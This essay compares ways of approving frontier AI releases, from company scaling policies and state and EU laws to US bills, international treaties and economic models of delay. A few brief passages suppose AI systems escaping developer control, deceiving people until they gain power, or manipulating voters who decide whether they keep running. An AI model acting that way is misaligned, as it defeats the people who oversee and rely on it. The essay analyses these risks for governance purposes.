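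On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had now met the threshold. In the explanation Zinner quotes from the filing, the company relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark results show acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, but it also makes the decision hard to check. METR could examine the data behind the August report, but Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish.

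It is unclear how much practical effect the determination has. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the R&D threshold. A day before the filing, however, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The company as a whole had crossed the threshold, but in its view none of its released models had.

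Even when the review is compulsory, the reviewer only comments and does not give approval. Anthropic asks for the comments within 30 days but does not yet require them to arrive before the board and the Trust consider the report. Reviewers may publish criticism, must have no financial interest in the company, and need the Trust's approval. The Trust gained the power to approve reviewers and to demand a review in April 2026. These protections are useful because an embarrassing public review hurts a company, but the company can still go ahead despite the criticism.

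The evidence that makes a model alarming can be too sensitive to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up, but left them free to publish their main conclusions about risk. Inside Anthropic, the July version of the policy reduced the guaranteed audience for the complete Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The rest receive a lightly redacted copy. As models have become more capable, outside review has increased, but access to the full evidence has narrowed.

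Anthropic's strictest step that autumn was to voluntarily pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's measures as first steps towards legislation that would include testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Release approval can't be stricter than a pause, but the executives who chose this one can presumably end it.

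### The other frameworks, and how firm any of them are

OpenAI also gave the decision to its chief executive. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. The same people decide at both levels. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects. The board can reverse the decision.

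Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests that are meant to show when a model is approaching one. Once a model reaches a level, its developers must write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

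A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The board must approve changes, in consultation with the Trust. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only with the required safeguards or, if those were not ready, with prompt interim measures. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

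*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company would not follow in practice. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Both points seem right to me, and both support the conclusion that a promise a company can revise protects outsiders much less than a law.

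### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no frontier AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. The three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under SB 53, Alder could release Heron without anyone's approval, but it would have to publish a safety framework, publish a report on the model at release, and tell the state about serious incidents.

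AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the company's proposals, which would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what California and New York already require.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Under Article 55, the developer of a model above the Act's 10²⁵ threshold must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Under Article 93, the European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Alder does not need the Commission's approval before releasing Heron.

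### The bills in the US Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a trigger of more than 10²⁶ operations, which officials could adjust, and duties that grow with the size of the developer. Large developers would publish and follow a safety framework. The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to continually assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. Scrutiny would therefore be more independent at higher tiers, but the tiers depend on company size, and the required assessments are not a form of approval.

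A Senate draft comes closer to requiring approval for release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

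The third proposal was a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to congressional offices before Politico published it on 16 October. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

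Under the procedure TechSpot describes, independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and possibly paid by the developer, would examine the company and its models from time to time. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. The department would then have to put the evidence before a federal judge in Washington, who would decide. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

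So the evaluator, the department and the judge must all agree to stop a release, which makes releases harder to refuse, not harder to approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each party recognises a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Under this rule, they stop 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of the dangerous models and almost none of the harmless ones. If the same reviewers must instead all agree to allow a release, they stop 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99 percent, of the dangerous models, along with about 27 percent of the harmless ones.

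The leaked draft is also narrower than the proposals behind it. Among the options in Anthropic's framework, an agency could seek to prohibit further releases if a required evaluation was missing, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework made imminence a condition only for emergency measures taken before a court had ruled. The draft makes it a condition for any prohibition, although imminence is hard to prove for an unreleased model.

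Critics attacked the draft at once. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. He also worried that passing it would block stronger rules later, which is a serious objection to any plan that starts with light rules and relies on Congress to tighten them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

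Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the framework into legal language for a few offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it unsatisfactory. Anthropic has since said it will revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

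| Rule | Trigger | Who approves or blocks | If nobody decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Judged capability in four areas | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and Trust too | No default set | None outside the company |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | Chief executive or a delegate | Release waits for safeguards | Board can reverse |
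| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Critical capability level | Internal governance body | Release waits | None outside the company |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nobody | Release goes ahead | No decision to appeal |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, which can restrict or recall | Release goes ahead | EU courts |
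| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations; more duties for larger developers | Outside verifiers assess but do not approve | Work continues during assessment | No approval to appeal |
| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Government can block | Not public | Federal court |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Imminent threat above the damage or casualty threshold | Federal judge, on the Commerce Department's evidence | Release goes ahead | A court decides from the start |

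### More safeguards, but seldom more approvers

Almost everything in the table that tightens with capability is a safeguard or a duty to produce evidence. This makes sense because a filter that stops Heron from explaining how to grow a pathogen reduces the harm directly, while another approver helps only if they notice something the others missed.

But someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At all three companies, the people who judge this work for the developer or sit on its board, except when Anthropic's Trust has to approve. They may be careful and sincere, but they bear little of the harm that their decisions could cause outside the company. This matters more as the stakes rise, so a rule that tightened consistently with capability would require more independent approvers as well as stronger safeguards.

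Anthropic accepts much of this. It states in its framework for governments that self-assessment is not enough, and suggests in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. Of the bills before Congress or in draft, the Senate negotiators' version comes closest to giving a third party that power over the most capable models, but its terms were still unsettled in September.

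## The view that the most capable systems need the consent of many

A company that strengthens its safeguards still decides for everyone else whether they are strong enough. Some people find this unacceptable for the most capable systems, because a machine that could outthink all of humanity could also harm everyone. They want many more people to agree before anyone builds one, as Buchanan and Tullock's theory suggests when the external cost is very high. But proposals differ widely on whose consent is needed, from the general public to a council of two governments.

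### A ban until scientists and the public agree

On 22 October 2025, more than 800 AI experts and public figures called for a halt to the development of AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on such development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has since passed 71,000 signatures.

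Neither condition comes with a test. Judging whether there is a scientific consensus requires deciding how many scientists must agree and how much risk they may tolerate. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62 percent presumably thought the chance was lower, so if "consensus" only meant that most researchers put the chance of disaster below 10 percent, they had reached it two years before the statement came out. They might never reach a consensus that required nearly all of them to put the chance below 0.1 percent. The signatories probably meant something closer to this stricter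 standard.

Public buy-in is just as hard to define. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, describes a US poll in which 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current unregulated path. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone who didn't choose that path as an opponent. The poll also measured support for a ban, and a vote on lifting one could turn out quite differently. Many of the 64 percent might drop their objection once scientists agreed, in which case requiring public buy-in would add little to requiring scientific agreement. It would add much more if people outside the United States also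 had to agree, since they would bear the same risk.

The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions hold, and the ban stays in place until somebody decides that they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says in the press release that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. It resembles a licensing system with the burden of proof on the developer, except that the statement doesn't name a licensing body.

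### Two thirds of the vote

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes an international body that would both approve large training runs and build advanced AI. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, which set up the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states had votes in proportion to their use of the system, and a private company established by the US government managed it for the first 15 years.

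"Intelsat for AGI" is a proposed international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to do the work. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, nobody in a member country could train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. Overseers would also have to verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. If Heron needed more than 10²⁷ operations, Alder would have to apply to an international body before training began.

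Voting power depends on ownership. The United States gets 52 percent, and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent is reserved for countries in good standing, including non-members that stay out of frontier training. The remaining 23 percent is for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies get no vote. A simple majority decides ordinary questions, so the United States can decide them alone. The treaty doesn't list approval of outside training runs as a major decision, so Alder's application would apparently be an ordinary question.

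Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, need two thirds of the vote. The United States can block any of them, because everyone else together has only 48 percent, but it can't pass one alone. If all the other founders support it, it reaches 67 percent, just over two thirds. If one founder with an average holding refuses, the total falls to about 65 percent and the United States needs votes from non-founders.

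According to Forethought's summary, two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) must also agree, but the draft treaty text omits this requirement. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares and that all equity carries votes.

| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Two thirds of votes? | Six of nine founders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | No | No |
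| United States and all other founders | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| United States and seven other founders | 65% | No | Yes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | Yes | No |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | No | Yes |

The second requirement lets any four founders block a major decision. Without it, the United States could ignore its co-founders and bargain with newer members instead. Omitting it matters even more if companies buy a lot of the equity. If they buy the whole 23 percent and nobody else gets the votes that would have gone with it, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and can pass major decisions by itself unless the founders' consent is also required.

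Forethought would back up the votes with hardware controls. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If the technology allows, unlocking a model's weights would also require the consent of two thirds of the founders. Both measures would guard against the United States taking over once AGI exists.

Forethought concedes that this arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends the 52 percent as necessary for American participation. The note's author has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the note, partly because AI may speed up its own development less than the author expected. Another reason is that ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

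### A halt that two governments could lift

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and would halt development instead of sharing control of it. Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's threshold, so Heron would be illegal. Training that took between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires written permission from American and Chinese inspectors present at the training site, and either side can refuse.

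The same two governments would decide when larger-scale development could resume. The agreement has no end date, and no clause lifts the restrictions once developers pass some test. Amendments need consensus on an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt their proposals. A technical body could raise the limits or grant exceptions, such as for medical technology, but either government could veto these changes.

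Scher and colleagues suggest that, before lifting the restrictions, the governments might look for a years-long record of alignment researchers solving the problems they work on, and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. They think all this could take decades. The list is more concrete than the 2025 statement, but it is only advice to the Council. The two governments could resume development without the scientists' agreement, or refuse to resume after getting it.

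A country couldn't escape the veto by leaving. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then pursued superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its facilities or, as a last resort, attack them.

The veto can also prevent the limits from getting stricter. The head of the technical body could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, in four years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. The agreement restricts research to slow this trend. If the trend continues anyway, the limit has to fall to remain equally strict, and either government can block the reduction.

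### Giving weight to the number of supporters

The voters in both of these schemes are governments, whereas *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) would let the people affected by an AI agent vote on whether it may keep running. Each person contributes a special currency for or against the agent. The system scores each side by adding the square roots of its contributions and squaring the total. Five supporters who give 4 each therefore score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100, while one objector who gives 36 scores 6², or 36. The objector loses despite contributing more than all the supporters combined, because the formula gives more weight to contributions spread across many people.

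Support must also reach a minimum level, and it must exceed the opposition by a set margin before the agent can start. A second margin, usually lower, applies to keeping it running. If these margins are 50 and 20, the lead of 64 in the example is enough to start the agent. If a second objector gives 4, the opposition grows to (6 + 2)², or 64, and the lead shrinks to 36. The agent may continue, although it couldn't have started with a lead that small. A third objector giving 4 raises the opposition to 100, which reduces the lead to zero, and the agent has to stop. A larger lead gives the agent more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that no vote can raise.

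Money still has some influence, since the lone objector could stop the agent by giving just over 80, four times what the supporters gave in total. The formula protects a crowd from one rich opponent, but it does less to protect one person who would be badly hurt when a crowd has a little to gain. To make up for this, the deployer posts a bond, which goes to objectors if the agent harms them. The scheme also depends on identity checks. If the objector with 36 could pose as nine people giving 4 each, that side would count as 324.

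Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from the scheme's scope. They think the scheme would suit an agent that allocates a city's electricity, for example, but would be a poor fit for general-purpose chatbots. A city might therefore use the formula for an agent built on Heron, but the formula can't be used to decide whether Alder should release Heron. The main unsolved problem, in their view, is that the agent might manipulate the people voting on it. A more capable agent would presumably be better at that, so the highest-stakes votes would be the least trustworthy.

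### Holdouts and permanent vetoes

If two governments must both agree, each can demand something in return. China or the United States could refuse to approve a harmless training run until the other made a concession on tariffs. Scher and colleagues would keep this manageable by limiting how many parties must agree. Forethought also prefers a small founding group, partly because it could reach agreement faster, and sees possible stalemate in the Security Council as a drawback of a UN-led project. Fewer vetoes make bargaining easier but leave most of the people at risk without a say.

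A government might also gain from keeping the ban. MIRI's agreement leaves existing models in use, so a country that benefits from them could keep judging the evidence for resuming development inadequate, as could a country that expected to fall behind once development restarted. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* makes a related criticism of the 2025 statement, arguing that nobody can cleanly meet either of its conditions, so the ban is effectively permanent unless people decide to lift it anyway. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met such conditions.

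Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept reducing the risk to a tolerable level, because never building one would also have serious downsides. This answers the objection only if someone sets the tolerable level in advance, since otherwise a government that likes the ban can always ask for more evidence. Alternatively, the restrictions could expire unless both governments renewed them. But then either government could end the ban by doing nothing, which is a worse default if the harm can't be undone.

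### The argument over the 2025 statement

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who debated Tegmark on Shapira's *Doom Debates*, objected that the signatories had endorsed a goal without confronting what achieving it would require. Mowshowitz summarises Ball's argument as saying that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

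The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on a goal first and work out specific plans later. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. He added that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "never", because his concern was the demand for safety first, and he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Ball's objection surprised one signatory, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed this condition was meant as a concession to people like him.

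MIRI's agreement supports Ball on one point. Mowshowitz had argued that a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for several years, since the statement's loudest critics thought superintelligence was further off than that. But Scher and colleagues present their agreement as an example of what the prohibition could look like, and its limit is lower than the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They set the limit so low because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A ban with that much margin for error would stop many harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

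The defenders have a better case on unchecked power. Scher and colleagues argue that without a ban, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence that does what they want, which would give them far more power than any inspector has. Their agreement also divides power. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, and each would have a veto over the technical body. But these checks mainly protect the two governments from each other. They do much less for a researcher whose work the technical body prohibits, or for a country that never joined and whose data centres the members may attack.

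## The view that capability is the wrong trigger

Company frameworks, bills and proposed bans mostly use some measure of capability to decide when approval should become stricter. Some critics would instead base that decision on how people use a model, how much damage a mistake would do, or which company built it. Others want approval to stay light at every level of capability, because delaying a useful technology costs money and sometimes leads to deaths.

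### Harm depends on the setting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for regulating how AI is used. Their main point is that whether an ability is harmful depends on facts the model often doesn't have. Suppose someone asks Heron to collect public information about a company's staff and write a persuasive email to one of them. A salesperson might make the same two requests as a thief who wants passwords. If Alder trains Heron to refuse, the salesperson gets no help, while the thief can split the job into smaller requests that look innocent.

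Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at the points an attack has to get past. These include filters that catch suspicious email, browsers that block malicious sites, and checks on people who order materials that could be used in a biological weapon. Such defences work whichever model the attacker used, if any.

Approval still has a place in this view. American regulators can revoke a company's permission to run self-driving cars, and Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. That kind of licence depends on how the cars drive, whatever else the software can do. Similarly, the EU's rule that two people must confirm a facial match applies equally to weak and strong models.

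Choosing which uses need approval is the hard part. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling whole fields as high-risk, because tasks within a field can differ more than the fields do. An insurer might use Heron to read scanned forms or to reject claims, but only rejecting claims could leave a sick customer without treatment.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses a Texas bill to show how broadly a badly drafted rule can apply. The bill, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. Read literally, it might have covered a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A use-based rule can burden millions of users, while a rule for frontier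 models affects a handful of developers.

### The objection to licensing models

Narayanan and Kapoor classify licences to build or distribute models as a form of nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain a technology. They expect this approach to fail because the methods are widely known and the cost of using them keeps falling. While the limits held, a few companies would supply everyone, so a flaw in one popular model could expose all the products built on it.

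The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that adversaries can match the best models within months. Restricting a release therefore delays them by a few months at most, and a government that wanted a longer delay would need increasingly severe controls, including on models with public weights.

They judge a government measure by whether it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies for what others might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law would do the first two, but not the third if Congress passed it in the ordinary way. They regard voluntary tests before release as a much milder step that could give defenders time to prepare.

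### How well compute and test scores track danger

The evidence against compute thresholds comes mostly from small models that performed unexpectedly well. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 and trained to reason before answering, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that either small model reached 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier Chinese model, used less than a third of the EU's threshold, which is lower than California's.

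It is also unclear which computation should count toward a threshold. Suppose Heron's final training run takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and Alder spends another 2 × 10²⁵ generating artificial text to train it on. Heron exceeds California's threshold only if generating the text counts. Similar questions arise about failed runs and models that keep learning after release. Developers have an incentive to prefer whichever answer keeps them under the threshold.

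This evidence is limited to individual models from 2024 and 2025, and it doesn't show how often a threshold would miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. Mathematics and coding scores are indirect measures of danger, although coding skill matters for cyberattacks. The examples do show that a model can fall below a compute threshold and still be among the most capable, so high compute is a better reason to test a model than low compute is to skip testing it.

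Test scores are closer to what matters, but a high score doesn't always mean high danger. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard equipment for defenders. A rule restricting every tool that was superhuman at finding flaws would have taken them away from the people who repair software. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a bad period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. A tool with a given score may therefore pose little danger to a bank with a good security team but a lot to a school or hospital without one.

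Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different problem with using dangerous abilities as the trigger. If discovering that Heron can help make a pathogen means months of extra review, Alder has a reason not to test for that ability. The problem is serious when developers choose their own tests, and smaller when outsiders choose and run them.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. Spending changes more slowly than technology and is easier for lawmakers to follow. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from a single model, such as a spy on the staff or a stolen research secret. In one of their examples, a company has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model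 with that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together, even though each might be fairly safe alone.

A company-based rule also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Alder might have to report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called the result Heron 2 or an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, and they describe options ranging from publishing information to licences like those for nuclear plants. They therefore propose who should face the rules, and their proposal is compatible with strict approval or none.

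Alder could try to escape by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and the few companies at the frontier would struggle to hide this. A harder problem is that smaller companies may eventually be able to build dangerous models for much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Spending is also partly a stand-in for capability, since their sample law counts only spending on research aimed at models with broad abilities comparable to a person's.

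### Congress as the approver

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026, Institute for Law & AI) applies use-based approval to the government itself. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations, and ban AI from them by default. A president who wanted to use Heron to pick out criminal suspects would have to describe the system, its safeguards, its authorised users and its test results. Congress would then vote on a law allowing that deployment. Unlisted uses of the same model, such as by a weather agency, would not need this approval.

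O'Keefe worries that AI could remove a check on presidents. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders because they have consciences or fear prosecution, but developers could build an AI system that always obeys. One such system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. He imagines one that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find crimes. It would probably find thousands, and a malicious government could use it to investigate only its opponents.

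Officials and suppliers who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. Testing, development, and narrow systems that perform specific tasks would not need separate approval. The exemption for narrow systems means the rule still depends partly on capability, because a system with broader abilities can replace more civil servants.

The obvious objection is that gridlock in Congress would keep the ban in place, even for a system that would help catch murderers. O'Keefe considers this a reasonable concern, but expects an automated executive branch without stronger oversight to be disastrous. He proposes a new congressional office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, and would let Congress authorise routine changes in advance. This slow procedure would be a poor way to approve most uses of AI, but it seems justified for powers that a government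 could use against its own citizens, because elected representatives are the only people in the process who answer to those citizens separately from the president.

### Harm before anyone chooses a use

Approval tied to use comes too late for some harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if training leaves a model inclined to deceive people, the problem exists before any customer decides how to use the model, and customers are unlikely to find it. Alder's staff might also use Heron to design its successor before any outsider has tested Heron. And if Alder publishes the weights, a licensing rule for banks won't stop someone from downloading Heron and using it to attack a bank.

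Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a reckless system would fail early. This describes well how a cautious hospital buys software, but it applies less well to a developer with strong reasons to use its newest model at once. A deceptive system might also behave well until it gained more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

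A use-based rule could cover part of this gap by treating AI research inside a frontier company as a high-consequence use that needs separate approval. It can't cover published weights this way, because nobody knows who will download them or why. Capability is therefore among the best evidence available for deciding whether to release them.

Whether approval is worthwhile depends partly on timing. If rivals will match Heron within months anyway, refusing its release gains only those months, but defenders could use them to repair vulnerable software. Approvers have to weigh the value of that time against the benefits everyone else loses while Heron is withheld.

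### What economic models say about delay

The second group of critics gives that cost the most weight. Several economists and philosophers have tried to model it, and their results sometimes support moving quickly and sometimes support delay.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a fixed risk of human extinction. He uses American figures to value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. At a 1 percent risk, another year of use therefore brings an expected loss worth 6 percent of consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so society should go ahead. At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is 12 percent, so society should stop at once. The gain and the expected loss are equal at a risk of 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

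As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so even at a 1 percent risk there comes a time to stop. When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with a number, γ. A higher γ means the value falls faster.

| γ, with a 1 percent yearly risk | Best length of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
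|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. He is cautious at higher values of γ, with an important exception for medicine. If AI also makes people live longer, a much larger risk can be worth taking, because the gain and the loss are both years of life.

In Jones's simple model, waiting doesn't make AI any safer, so the model can't show whether a review is worthwhile. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, considers whether to pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code that had stopped it from finding the best overall choice. With the corrected code, the best choice in some cases is to pause.

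*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may cause harm, with society learning about the risks over time. In their model, the best policy is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, which supports tightening rules as capability rises. But Acemoglu and Lensman also find that the same rule for every sector is generally not enough, which supports the critics who want rules to depend on use. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that an earlier version of the paper favoured a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

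In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a much stronger case for speed. He counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If safe superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

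That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, he often favours a delay, typically of less than ten years. His assumptions imply that about 2.5 percent of people die during each year of delay. If the risk at launch is 20 percent and future years count as much as present ones, waiting another year is worthwhile when it lowers that risk by more than about two percentage points.

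Bostrom would often move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for some months, or a few years, before full deployment. Researchers could make faster progress during the pause because they would have the real system to study. This favours light approval for training and stricter approval for release. He would also rather base the release decision on test results than fix the delay in advance, although the tests in his model are weak enough that a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes four times out of five.

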